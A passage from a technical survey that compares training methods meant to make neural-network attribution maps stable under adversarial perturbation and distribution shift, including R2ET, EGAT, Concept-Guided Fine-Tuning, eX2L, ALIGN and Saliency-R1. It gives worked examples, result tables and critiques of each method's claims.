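U is a uniform distribution over the pixels, the two P's are the attribution maps for the runner-up class and the true class (rescaled to sum to 1), and KL measures how far a map is from uniform. Minimising this spreads the runner-up's map over the image and concentrates the true class's map on a few pixels.

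The second penalty depends on each pixel's attribution a and its change Δ under the perturbation. It is |Δ| if the change opposes the original attribution and |a·Δ| if it reinforces it. For example, the penalty is 0.1 for a pixel that falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and 0.05 for one that rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Sarkar and colleagues argue that changes to important pixels should be penalised more, but their formula does this only for changes that reinforce the attribution. A fall of 0.1 gets the same penalty whether the pixel started at 0.5 or at 0.1.

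This method calculates Δ as IG(x, x′), on the assumption that this equals the difference between the two images' ordinary attribution maps. The two are equal if the model adds up the separate effects of its features, but not in general. For example, if f = x₁·x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the ordinary attribution changes from (0, 0) to (½, ½), a difference of (½, ½), whereas IG from the first point to the second is (0, 1). Both this method and RAR therefore penalise a quantity related to the change in the ordinary attribution map, rather than the change itself.

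The table compares the methods on photographs of flowers, clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and handwritten digits (MNIST). An attacker perturbed each test image to change its attribution without changing the prediction. Overlap covers the top 1,000 pixels for flowers and the top 100 for the other datasets. The RAR column shows results for IG-SUM-NORM.

| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | RAR | Sarkar and colleagues |
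|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers: accuracy | 86.8% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Flowers: top-k overlap | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 69.5% |
| Flowers: Kendall's tau | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Clothing: accuracy | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Clothing: top-k overlap | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| Clothing: Kendall's tau | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Traffic signs: accuracy | 98.6% | 97.6% | 95.7% | 97.6% |
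| Traffic signs: top-k overlap | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Traffic signs: Kendall's tau | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Digits: accuracy | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Digits: top-k overlap | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| Digits: Kendall's tau | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For flowers, the attack on the ordinary network left hardly more overlap than chance, since two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 128 × 128 image share about 6%. Ordinary adversarial training accounts for 48 of the 61 points of improvement on flowers, but only 7 of the 42 on clothing. Either of the two new penalties alone gave 68% overlap on flowers, so they seem to have much the same effect.

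On digits, the overlap is high but tau is low, likely because of the black background. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly 0, and a faint perturbation then puts hundreds of these unimportant pixels in an arbitrary order.

Using a larger network, Sarkar and colleagues raised the overlap on flowers to 95.5%, compared with 80.8% for adversarial training, but accuracy was lower, at 90.3% compared with 92.6%. They also compared their maps with those of an ordinarily trained network and found a rank correlation of 0.90 on flowers, compared with 0.80 for RAR. This is a weak test of quality, because the ordinary network may itself rely on the background.

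These two methods are now mainly of historical interest. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) tested RAR and several other defences on Grad-CAM in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. Ordinary adversarial training was very effective and outperformed dedicated defences. Its variants took 91 to 96 seconds to train, compared with 612 for RAR. All the techniques lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 to 22 percentage points. A team that expects attacks should therefore start with ordinary adversarial training, while one that doesn't may have little reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

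### Protecting the order of the top features

The methods so far reduce the distance between attributions, but people mostly look at which features rank highest. Suppose four features have scores of (0.50, 0.30, 0.28, 0.05) and the user sees the top two. Raising the first score to 0.90 changes the attribution by a Euclidean distance of 0.40, but the top two features stay the same. If the second and third scores are swapped instead, the distance is only about 0.03, yet one of the two features the user sees is replaced.

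Low curvature doesn't rule out such swaps. Halving a model's output also halves its gradient and curvature, and therefore the bound on how much the attributions can change. But the gaps between the features' attributions halve too, so a swap takes no larger a perturbation than before.

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced R2ET, which targets the gaps between feature attributions. The gap between a top-k feature i and a feature j outside the top k is h(i, j) = φᵢ(x) − φⱼ(x), where φ is the input gradient. The ranking thickness Θ(i, j) averages this gap along the line from x to a perturbed input x′, and then over many x′. If the features swap places along the line, the gap becomes negative there, which reduces the thickness.

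Calculating Θ would take many backward passes per image. The researchers instead use bounds for perturbations of size up to ε:

h(i, j) − (ε/2)·‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ ≤ Θ(i, j) ≤ h(i, j) + ε·(Lᵢ + Lⱼ)

Hᵢ is row i of H at x, and Lᵢ is the largest norm of that row within ε of x. To raise the lower bound, one can widen the gaps or reduce the curvature. R2ET does both by minimising

classification loss − λ₁ · Σ h(i, j) + λ₂ · ‖H(x)‖

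The sum covers every pairing of a top-k feature with a feature outside the top k. This adds only two backward passes per training step, whereas adversarial training for explanations may run a 40-step search.

The lower bound can fail for some networks because it uses the curvature only at x. For example, when x₁ moves from −0.1 to 0.1 in f = x₁ − ReLU(x₁) + 0.5x₂, the gradient changes from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The gap between its two components changes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the thickness is 0. But the curvature at the starting point is 0, so the bound gives a thickness of at least 0.5. For smooth networks and small ε, the bound is a reasonable approximation.

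Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, the 2024 version of the same work, also prove a stricter guarantee. No pair swaps places as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ min over pairs of h(i, j) / max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

with the maximum taken over inputs near x. If the smallest gap is 0.1 and the maximum is 2, the ranking survives any perturbation of length up to 0.05. Rescaling the model does not affect this ratio. Training on it directly turned out to be unstable, however, which is why R2ET uses separate terms.

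The next table shows the percentage of top features that stayed in the top k during an attack on the ranking. Here k is 8 for the three tabular datasets (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and 50 for the two image datasets and the two graph datasets (ADHD and BP).

| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Curvature penalty | Adversarial | R2ET | R2ET, gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
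| Bank | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| ADHD | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| BP | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 70.9 |

On the tabular datasets, switching to softplus kept at least 95% of the top features in place, while the curvature penalty did slightly worse than ordinary training, though it helped on images and graphs. Full R2ET was the best method for MNIST and ADHD but did worse than ordinary training on Bank. A variant that compares only the pairs with the smallest gaps was the best for CIFAR-10, at 78.0. Softplus is therefore the obvious first choice for tabular data, and the version of R2ET is best chosen on validation data.

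Chen and colleagues explain the uneven results by noting that the most robust model consistently had the greatest thickness, which R2ET raises only indirectly. The adversarial column is not a fair test of methods such as RAR because the researchers used a fast version with a single attack step, which is known to be unstable.

### Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues combined several of these ideas in Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training (EGAT). The objective has four parts:

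1. **Classification:** the ordinary loss on the original image.
2. **Adversarial:** a penalty on differences between the original and an attacked copy, in both the predicted probabilities and the Grad-CAM maps. The attack takes ten steps and may change each pixel by up to 0.02.
3. **Guidance:** a penalty on differences between the Grad-CAM map and a target mask.
4. **Mixing:** the consistency loss and L1 penalty from DRE, plus a classification loss on the blended image.

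The mask is a greyscale copy of the photograph, which takes no effort to produce, but brightness is a poor guide to where the object is. For a black cow on pale sand, the mask rewards the network for highlighting the sand. In 2020, Sarkar and colleagues described this weakness in an earlier method that makes saliency maps resemble the image. They wrote that it fails when the object is darker than its surroundings or when there are bright pixels elsewhere.

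The main experiments use VLCS and Terra Incognita. Both are benchmarks for distribution shift, but here the researchers split each photograph collection or camera location into training, validation and test images. The results are therefore in-distribution. The table shows averages over the four collections or locations, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency multiplied by 100:

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
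|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS, ERM | 85.2% | 15.7% | 12.9 | 24.4 |
| VLCS, EGAT | 87.2% | 62.8% | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Terra Incognita, ERM | 84.4% | 10.5% | 52.3 | 25.8 |
| Terra Incognita, EGAT | 84.2% | 50.1% | 66.2 | 48.8 |
| Terra Incognita, EGAT without the adversarial loss | 86.1% | 21.5% | 59.0 | 20.8 |
| Terra Incognita, EGAT without the mask | 83.6% | 52.3% | 55.3 | 37.3 |

EGAT greatly improves accuracy under attack, mostly because of its adversarial loss. Its effect on explanations is mixed. On Terra Incognita, removing the highlighted regions hurts the prediction more than it does with ERM, but those regions alone are much less able to reproduce the prediction (lower sufficiency). When EGAT is trained without the adversarial loss, accuracy and sufficiency are both better than with ERM.

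The comparison also lacks an important baseline. It includes RAR's first version and a penalty on the input gradient, but not ordinary adversarial training, which did well in the tests by Hahnemann and colleagues. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain under attack depends on using explanations in training. Chen and colleagues also report 16% extra training time without naming the method they compare with. Relative to ERM, that would be surprisingly little, since a ten-step attack adds about ten forward and backward passes per batch.

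### What the EGAT lemma proves

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect better predictions under natural shift. They split each image into an object and a background, and assume that the label depends only on the object. Now compare two images with the same object but different backgrounds. If the background changes by Δ, the lemma states that

‖f(x_test) − f(x_train)‖ ≤ ‖∇_b f(x_train)‖ · ‖Δ‖ + (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

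∇_b f is the gradient with respect to the background, and κ is the maximum rate at which the explanation changes with the input. The explanation here is the input gradient, so κ bounds the curvature.

The inequality is correct, but stable explanations reduce only its second term. The earlier classifier, whose score for "cow" is 0.2·(animal) + 0.8·(grass), has a constant gradient, so κ is 0. If the grass disappears, the score still falls by 0.8, exactly the amount the first term allows. Reducing the first term requires making the model less sensitive to the background, which a penalty on changes in attribution does not do by itself.

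The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. A photograph from another collection shows a different animal, and a new camera changes the object's pixels as well as the background's. The proof does not use the assumption about the label, so the bound applies equally to a model that is consistently wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may fail if the evidence for a class varies between domains. They suggest that forcing attributions to stay stable can then bias the model towards features that do not transfer.

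The lemma concerns input gradients, but EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM maps, which can stay nearly constant while the gradient jumps. For example, if the output of the ReLU unit from the start of this section is the model's output, its Grad-CAM score moves only from 0 to 0.1 while its input gradient goes from 0 to 1. A small penalty on changes in Grad-CAM therefore does not guarantee a small κ.

A separate theorem in the same paper bounds the error on new data, but it assumes that the new data come from the training distribution.

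### From small perturbations to natural shift

EGAT's training attack can change each pixel by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If dark grass has a brightness of 0.3 and pale sand 0.8, replacing one with the other changes each background pixel by 0.5, or 25 times as much. The curvature bound then allows a change in the gradient at least 25 times as large, and the second term of the EGAT lemma grows by a factor of 625. Even modest increases in the size of the attack lowered EGAT's accuracy on Terra Incognita, to around 10–20% at the largest perturbations tested (up to 0.04).

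Training against small perturbations can even favour the wrong feature. Chen, Wu and colleagues thought it plausible that RAR would help to remove spurious correlations, but they did not test this. For a linear classifier with weights w, they proved that RAR with λ = 1 is the same as adversarial training, which lowers the correct output by ε·‖w‖₁ before computing the loss. Take the cows from the previous section, whose animal signal is 1 and background signal is 2:

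| Model (animal, background) | Output for a training cow | Worst output under a small attack | Output for a cow with a camel's background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only (2, 0) | 2 | 2 − 2ε | 2 |
| Background only (0, 1) | 2 | 2 − ε | −2 |

The background has the stronger signal, so it is harder to hide with a small perturbation, and training with RAR favours a model that relies on it. R2ET has a related problem because it widens the gap between the features currently ranked highest and the rest. If grass ranks first early in training, the penalty can keep it there.

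Whether such methods help under natural shift therefore has to be tested, and there is little direct evidence. In the cross-domain VLCS test from the previous section, where ERM averaged 61.5%, Chen and colleagues report 62.6% for RAR's first version, 63.6% for the penalty on the input gradient and 65.9% for EGAT. RAR beat ERM in six of the 12 combinations, and EGAT did so in 11. The table has no error bars. The ablation covers only in-distribution tests, so it doesn't show which part of EGAT helped in the cross-domain test. Chen and colleagues did not run a cross-domain test on Terra Incognita.

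The networks trained on Caltech101 show that robustness to small attacks can be a poor predictor of accuracy in a new domain. EGAT's accuracy on Caltech101 test images was 99.7%, and 98.2% under attack. Its accuracy on the other three collections averaged 41.3%, compared with 36.9% for ERM and 43.0% for the much simpler gradient penalty.

The researchers also varied the mask for these networks. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale image lowered EGAT's average on the other datasets from 41.3% to 38.4%, still slightly above ERM. Replacing the image with human-labelled masks raised the average to 47.5%, a gain of 6.2 points, which is larger than the original gap between EGAT and ERM.

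## Guiding attributions with masks, concepts or confounder labels

If every cow in the training images stands on grass, people have to indicate that grass is the wrong feature. They can mark the object with a mask, name its parts or label the background. For text, they can mark the words that justify a label. The loss then penalises attribution in the wrong place. A network that has learned to rely on the cow should also keep its attributions on the cow when the background changes, so stable attributions would be a by-product.

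### Penalising attribution outside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the basic penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). The user gives each training example a mask A, with Aᵢ = 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for all others. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ · Σᵢ (Aᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ)²

where f is the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes.

In the earlier linear cow example, other penalties favoured the background-only model (0, 1) over the animal-only model (2, 0). If f is the model's output, a mask over the background reverses this, because the background-only model has a penalty of λ and the animal-only model has none. If the annotator masks the animal by mistake, the background-only model has no penalty and the animal-only model has a penalty of 4λ, so training favours the background.

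Hand-drawn masks are expensive, and input gradients are often a poor guide to what a transformer uses. RobustViT (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) instead takes foreground masks from a self-supervised transformer and fine-tunes a pretrained vision transformer with a loss on its relevance maps. The loss lowers relevance in the background and raises it in the foreground, and it also encourages confident predictions.

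### Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (CFT), from March 2026, has the same three-part structure but directs relevance to specific parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. It works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists visible attributes of each class.
2. Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines whatever a text prompt names, searches for each attribute in 30 images of the class. The method discards attributes that appear in fewer than 15% of them. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes.
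3. For each training image, Grounded-SAM outlines the concepts that are present, and the method merges the outlines into one mask S.
4. AttnLRP computes a relevance map Φ with values between 0 and 1 for the patches of the image.
5. An update of the network's weights moves Φ towards S without changing the prediction.

The fine-tuning set has 1,500 images, three from each of the 500 classes. Checking the concepts takes another 15,000 images. Skipping this check lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary networks misclassify, from 27.9% to 26.0%.

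The loss combines two alignment terms and a term that preserves predictions:

L_concept = −average of ln Φ_p over patches p inside S

L_background = −average of ln(1 − Φ_p) over patches p outside S

L_preserve = −ln(probability of the predicted class)

total = 0.8 · (0.5 · L_concept + 1.2 · L_background) + 0.2 · L_preserve

Suppose an image has four patches, the mask covers the first two, and the relevance map is (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.1). L_concept is then 0.57 and L_background is 0.51. Most of L_background comes from the third patch, and lowering its relevance from 0.6 to 0.1 would reduce the term to 0.11.

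According to the paper, L_preserve is meant to keep the outputs consistent with those of the original network. But the target in the formula is the class the network currently predicts, so if an update changes the prediction, the term starts to reinforce the new one. The very low learning rates (at most 0.000003) probably make this rare.

Removing one term at a time shows what each contributes. These are accuracies for ViT-B:

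| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5% | 16.1% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| CFT | 82.6% | 24.1% | 42.3% | 36.3% |
| Without L_preserve | 79.8% | 18.0% | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Without L_background | 82.5% | 19.1% | 41.7% | 35.1% |
| Without L_concept | 81.3% | 24.1% | 42.1% | 34.4% |
| True label as the target of L_preserve | 82.6% | 21.4% | 41.6% | 34.6% |

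(ObjectNet shows everyday objects in unusual poses and places, and ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions.)

Removing the preserving term lowers accuracy on ImageNet by only 2.8 points, although the paper warns of a severe drop. The loss of robustness is more serious, since three-quarters of the gain on ImageNet-A disappears. L_concept adds no benefit on ImageNet-A, where nearly all the benefit of alignment comes from suppressing relevance outside the mask.

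Concept masks are somewhat better than whole-object masks, which are closer to the masks used in RobustViT. With the same loss, ViT-B reached 26.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A and 42.3% on ObjectNet with concept masks, compared with 24.1% and 41.7% with whole-object masks. Concept masks also raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.5% to 82.6%, while whole-object masks lowered it to 80.3%.

### How large the gains are

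The main results cover three vision transformers (ViT-B, DINOv2 and DeiT-III) and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-V2. Each cell gives accuracy before and after CFT, in per cent:

| Test set | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DeiT-III | ConvNeXt-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.4 → 81.4 | 81.1 → 81.4 | 82.2 → 82.6 | 86.5 → 87.3 |
| ImageNet-v2 (new images, similar distribution) | 68.3 → 69.2 | 71.3 → 71.9 | 72.4 → 73.1 | 74.5 → 75.3 |
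| ImageNet-A | 13.3 → 27.8 | 14.9 → 27.7 | 15.4 → 27.7 | 16.3 → 27.9 |
| ObjectNet | 33.3 → 54.3 | 34.9 → 53.9 | 35.4 → 54.2 | 36.2 → 54.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 30.3 → 48.5 | 31.4 → 48.5 | 32.1 → 48.3 | 32.9 → 48.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5 → 37.1 | 41.3 → 44.7 | 42.4 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 46.1 |
| Objects moved (SI-Score) | 34.3 → 39.2 | 35.1 → 39.1 | 34.7 → 39.1 | 35.1 → 39.0 |
| Objects rotated (SI-Score) | 40.3 → 52.2 | 41.1 → 51.9 | 42.0 → 51.6 | 41.7 → 51.6 |
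| Objects resized (SI-Score) | 55.3 → 63.2 | 56.0 → 63.0 | 55.9 → 63.1 | 56.1 → 63.1 |

Accuracy rises everywhere, including in-distribution, but the out-of-distribution figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For ViT-B, the gain on ObjectNet is 21.0 points here but only 7.2 in the ablation. On ImageNet-R, it is 18.2 points here and at most 2.9 in the ablations. The standard deviations over five seeds are all below 1 point, so chance can't explain these differences. The text describes the improvement on ImageNet-R as less pronounced, which fits the smaller figure. Surprisingly, four such different networks also end up within half a point of each other on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

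The project page for *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* advertises the larger gains, but the smaller ones are a safer basis for planning. For ViT-B, the smaller gains are about 8 points on ImageNet-A, 7 on ObjectNet and 2 to 3 on ImageNet-R.

CFT's advantage over other methods is also smaller than it looks. On ImageNet-A, ViT-B reached 18.5% with a fine-tuning version of Right for the Right Reasons and 25.1% with RRDA, which uses explanations to choose data augmentations. RRDA achieves about four-fifths of CFT's gain. Across the four networks, CFT's lead over RRDA is 2.0 to 2.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.4 to 3.2 on ObjectNet and at most 0.3 on sketches. There is no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,500 images, so it is unclear how much that alone would have helped.

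The most convincing result is that accuracy also improved on the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning. Averaged over the four networks, it rose by 8.0 points on ImageNet-A and 6.5 on ObjectNet for these classes, compared with 7.3 and 6.1 for the classes included in fine-tuning. CFT therefore seems to reduce reliance on backgrounds in general, not just for the classes it was tuned on.

### Separating the object from a labelled confounder

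A confounder is an attribute that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as the background behind a dog. Labelling each background as "snow" or "jungle" is much cheaper than outlining each dog. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, use such labels to train two networks side by side, one to predict the breed and the other to predict the background. They compute a Grad-CAM map for each and penalise the similarity S of the two maps:

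loss = ℓ(breed) + λ_c · ℓ + λ_sim · S(breed map, background map)

The method treats the Grad-CAM weights as constants, so it never differentiates a gradient. Training still takes about twice as long as ERM because there are two networks. At test time, only the breed classifier is needed.

The researchers screened 11 measures of similarity and tested five in full. The best was the negative mean absolute difference between the maps, but it also favours highlighting regions that have nothing to do with either label. If the picture has three regions (dog, ground, sky) and the background map is (0, 1, 0), a breed map of (1, 0, 0) differs from it by 0.67 on average. A breed map of (1, 0, 1), which also highlights the sky, differs by 1 and so has a lower loss. Cosine similarity to the background map is 0 for both breed maps, so it does not favour highlighting the sky.

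Spawrious is a benchmark of computer-generated dog pictures. In its hard version, each breed appears against two backgrounds in training and different ones in testing. The table shows average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of breed and background. The ± values are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training | Sampling | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
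|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Random | 77.4% ± 2.4 | 54.9% ± 2.5 |
| GroupDRO | Group-balanced | 77.7% ± 2.2 | 54.4% ± 1.4 |
| eX2L, mean absolute difference | Group-balanced | 82.2% ± 3.9 | 66.3% ± 8.7 |
| eX2L, cosine | Group-balanced | 81.4% ± 7.5 | 64.3% ± 13.3 |
| eX2L, soft Dice (an overlap score) | Group-balanced | 76.1% ± 4.5 | 54.1% ± 7.8 |
| eX2L, structural similarity | Group-balanced | 74.2% ± 6.6 | 46.1% ± 11.9 |
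| eX2L, Jensen–Shannon distance | Group-balanced | 60.8% ± 24.1 | 38.0% ± 36.1 |

The best version beats ERM by 11.4 points in the worst group, but with three runs each, a 95% confidence interval for this difference is roughly −8 to 31 points. The interval also doesn't account for picking this version as the best of five, three of which did worse than ERM. A team that trains a single model could easily get a much worse result than the average.

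Group-balanced sampling, which draws equally from every group in the training data, complicates the comparison because ERM did not use it. This matters most on Waterbirds, where most landbirds are photographed against land and most waterbirds against water. ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 23.7%, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO and 87.5% for the best version of eX2L, both with balanced groups. In the screening runs, the cosine version of eX2L reached 85.7% on validation data with balanced sampling but only 18.1% with random sampling. The version using the mean absolute difference reached 85.7% and 53.4%, respectively. Most of the advantage over ERM on Waterbirds may therefore come from the sampling, but confirming this would require an ERM model trained with balanced groups.

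eX2L depends on balanced groups, probably because the background classifier can otherwise guess the background from the bird. That classifier's map then highlights the bird, and the penalty pushes the bird classifier away from the feature it should use. Balancing removes this shortcut if every combination of bird and background exists in the training data.

On hard Spawrious, balanced sampling can't supply the missing combinations of breed and background, and GroupDRO, which used it, did no better than ERM. The 11.9-point lead over GroupDRO is therefore better evidence for the map penalty. But the lead was only 2.8 points (50.4% against 47.7%) when Medina and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with the larger ConvNeXt-Base, and they give no error bars for that comparison.

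The method also assumes that the label and the confounder appear in different parts of the image. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is blond hair and the confounder is gender. Predicting either may depend on the hair, and eX2L only equalled GroupDRO, at 84.1%. Even when the label and confounder appear in different places, keeping the maps apart does not guarantee that the label classifier ignores the confounder. If a picture shows both snow and pine trees, the background classifier's map can highlight the trees while the breed classifier relies on the snow.

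### Masks that are worse than no mask

Image segmentation tools can outline objects without human help, but the outlines may be wrong. In Hong, Chen and colleagues, in *From Attribution to Action*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, the proposed alternative is ALIGN, a method that learns the masks during training. A small convolutional network, the masker, gives each pixel of an image x a value between 0 and 1. It learns to make this difference as close to 1 as possible:

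P(correct class | x with only the masked region kept) − P(correct class | x with the masked region removed)

Additional penalties keep the mask small and smooth. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating the masker and the classifier. The classifier's loss penalizes differences between its Grad-CAM map and the mask, and also includes the blending terms from DRE.

The researchers also trained versions with no mask, with masks from the segmentation tool SAM, and with a greyscale copy of the photograph as the mask, as in EGAT. The table shows averages over the four VLCS collections and the four Terra Incognita locations. The test images come from the same collection or location as the training images.

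| Target for the saliency map | Accuracy, VLCS | Accuracy, Terra Incognita | Comprehensiveness, VLCS | Comprehensiveness, Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 78.7% | 10.8 | 39.7 |
| SAM mask | 85.7% | 78.6% | 9.1 | 38.3 |
| Greyscale image | 86.4% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 35.9 |
| Learned mask | 87.4% | 81.0% | 11.3 | 44.9 |

In the paper's table, SAM masks lowered accuracy on six of the eight datasets, although the text concludes that even the fixed masks improve on training without guidance. SAM masks also gave lower accuracy than the greyscale images on six datasets. In the examples Hong and colleagues show, SAM sometimes outlined the surroundings instead of the dog, broke the object into fragments or returned an almost empty mask.

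Their theoretical analysis distinguishes two kinds of mask error. If the mask includes background, the network can keep using the background and will be sensitive to a shift. If the mask leaves out useful parts of the object, a network that uses only the rest is at best equally accurate in-distribution, and usually less accurate. The masks in CFT carry the same risks, but CFT starts from a good pretrained solution and its preserving term resists large changes.

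ALIGN needs no user input, so its masks contain no outside information about which features are spurious. Suppose a classifier's probability for "cow" is 0.8 if only the grass is visible and 0.2 if only the animal is. A mask that selects the grass gives a difference of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and one that selects the animal gives −0.6. The masker will therefore learn to select the grass, and the classifier's loss will then pull its saliency map towards the grass as well. The size penalty makes this worse because it discourages a mask that covers both.

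For the same reason, one argument for the learned masks is weak. When the researchers blurred everything outside the mask, every classifier they tested was more accurate with the learned masks than with SAM's. But the masker had been trained to preserve a classifier's predictions, which gave it an advantage in this test. Human judges preferred the learned masks more narrowly, by 149 comparisons to 115.

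ALIGN averaged 65.9% accuracy in the cross-domain VLCS test, compared with 64.6% for ERM and 64.2% for DRE. It had the highest accuracy in eight of the 12 combinations but did worse than ERM in the other four. Its 1.3-point advantage over ERM is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between this ERM average and the lower one in the EGAT paper. There are no error bars, so the evidence for a gain under shift is weak.

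### Rewarding attention to the right region

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures, often after writing out their reasoning. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) guides such models with bounding boxes around the part of the picture that matters for each question. Its saliency maps add up the direct contributions of image patches to the scores of the generated words. For the final answer, the maps count only contributions that pass through the written reasoning. Computing the maps requires no backward pass.

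Instead of a penalty, the method uses a reward in reinforcement learning:

reward = correct answer (0 or 1) + correct format (0 or 1) + share of saliency inside the box

The model generates eight answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose two answers are both correct and well formatted, with 30% and 10% of their saliency in the box. Their rewards are 2.3 and 2.1, so the model learns to prefer the first. Without the saliency term, the rewards would be equal and training would not favor either answer over the other.

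The algorithm standardises the rewards within each group of answers, which can exaggerate trivial differences. In a group of two, rewards of 2.3 and 2.1 become +1 and −1, and so do rewards of 2.21 and 2.20. When all the answers are correct, noise in the saliency maps can therefore have as much influence as a real difference.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, first on about 273,000 worked examples and then with the reward on 8,080 questions with boxes. For the larger model, the share of saliency inside the box rose from 19% to 30%, compared with 25% for the same kind of training without the saliency reward. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 65.1% to 68.6%, and they attribute about 1.5 points of that gain to the saliency reward. Training with the saliency reward alone, without checking whether answers were correct, lowered accuracy by only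 0.6 points. On MMBench, the final model scored a point lower than the original.

Gong and colleagues tested the fidelity of their maps with deletion and insertion, and the maps did as well as or better than most alternatives. However, they ran this test on a model that had not yet been trained on the maps. Training could increase the reward by making the direct contributions look right while information from elsewhere reaches the answer indirectly, through other layers or words. Repeating the test on the trained model would show whether this happened.

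### What the user supplies, and what can go wrong

| Method | What the user supplies | How wrong guidance causes harm | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFT | Class names and a few images per class | The language model names a part of the background, or the segmentation tool misses a part of the object | OOD accuracy, overlap with object masks |
| eX2L | A confounder label for every training image | The labels omit a confounder, or it occupies the same pixels as the object | OOD accuracy, similarity of internal features between backgrounds |
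| ALIGN | Only the class labels | The mask copies the classifier's own shortcut | Accuracy in-distribution and OOD, comprehensiveness and sufficiency in-distribution |
| Saliency-R1 | A question, an answer and a bounding box for each image | The box leaves out context that the answer depends on | Benchmark accuracy, share of saliency inside the box |

A CFT concept can sound sensible and still be a spurious feature, which makes the risk easy to overlook. The paper gives "water" as useful evidence for a duck and "branch" for a lorikeet. On Waterbirds, water is the spurious feature, so a mask that includes it would reward the shortcut. Someone should read the concept list before training and delete anything that may change after the shift. For medical and satellite images, where the language model's suggestions may be imprecise, the paper recommends concept lists from experts. CFT is also weak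 on parts that cover less than 2% of the image, because Grounded-SAM often misses them.

eX2L can miss a confounder that nobody thought to label. If a hospital labels each X-ray by scanner but not by whether a chest tube is present, the penalty does not discourage the model from relying on the tube. A small set of labelled images from the new population can reveal such omissions, because accuracy on them will stay low for some groups.

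Correct guidance can fail too, because it constrains only the attribution map. In a deep network, earlier layers mix neighbouring positions, so the features at the cow's position also contain information from its surroundings. A Grad-CAM map can therefore lie entirely on the cow while the prediction still depends on the grass.

None of the four studies measured attribution stability. CFT raised the share of pixels on which ViT-B's relevance maps agree with human object masks from 72% to 80%, but this was on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and CFT trains the maps to align with a mask. Saliency-R1 did not include a test of distribution shift. The gains in OOD accuracy are only indirect evidence of stability, because a network can become more accurate on new backgrounds while its maps still vary from one background to the next. The earlier test with pasted backgrounds would measure stability directly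 if it used an explainer that the training did not optimise.

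## Keeping explanations stable when a model is retrained or fine-tuned

The rejected loan applicant was told to raise their income, but that advice no longer applied after the bank updated its model. A mask can't prevent this, because income and credit score are both legitimate reasons for a decision, so neither should be suppressed. But if the two features were nearly interchangeable in the data, the bank can try to limit how much an update changes the attributions.

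Models are commonly updated by fine-tuning, which continues training from the old parameters, or by retraining, which starts again from random ones. Meyer and colleagues ask how much fine-tuning on shifted data can change a model's input gradient. They first bound the change in the parameters, then the resulting change in the gradient.

### From shifted data to new parameters

Let θ₁ be the old parameters, fitted to dataset D₁, and θ₂ the new ones, fitted to D₂. To measure the shift, pair each row of D₁ with a row of D₂ so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, and call this average d. The argument then goes as follows:

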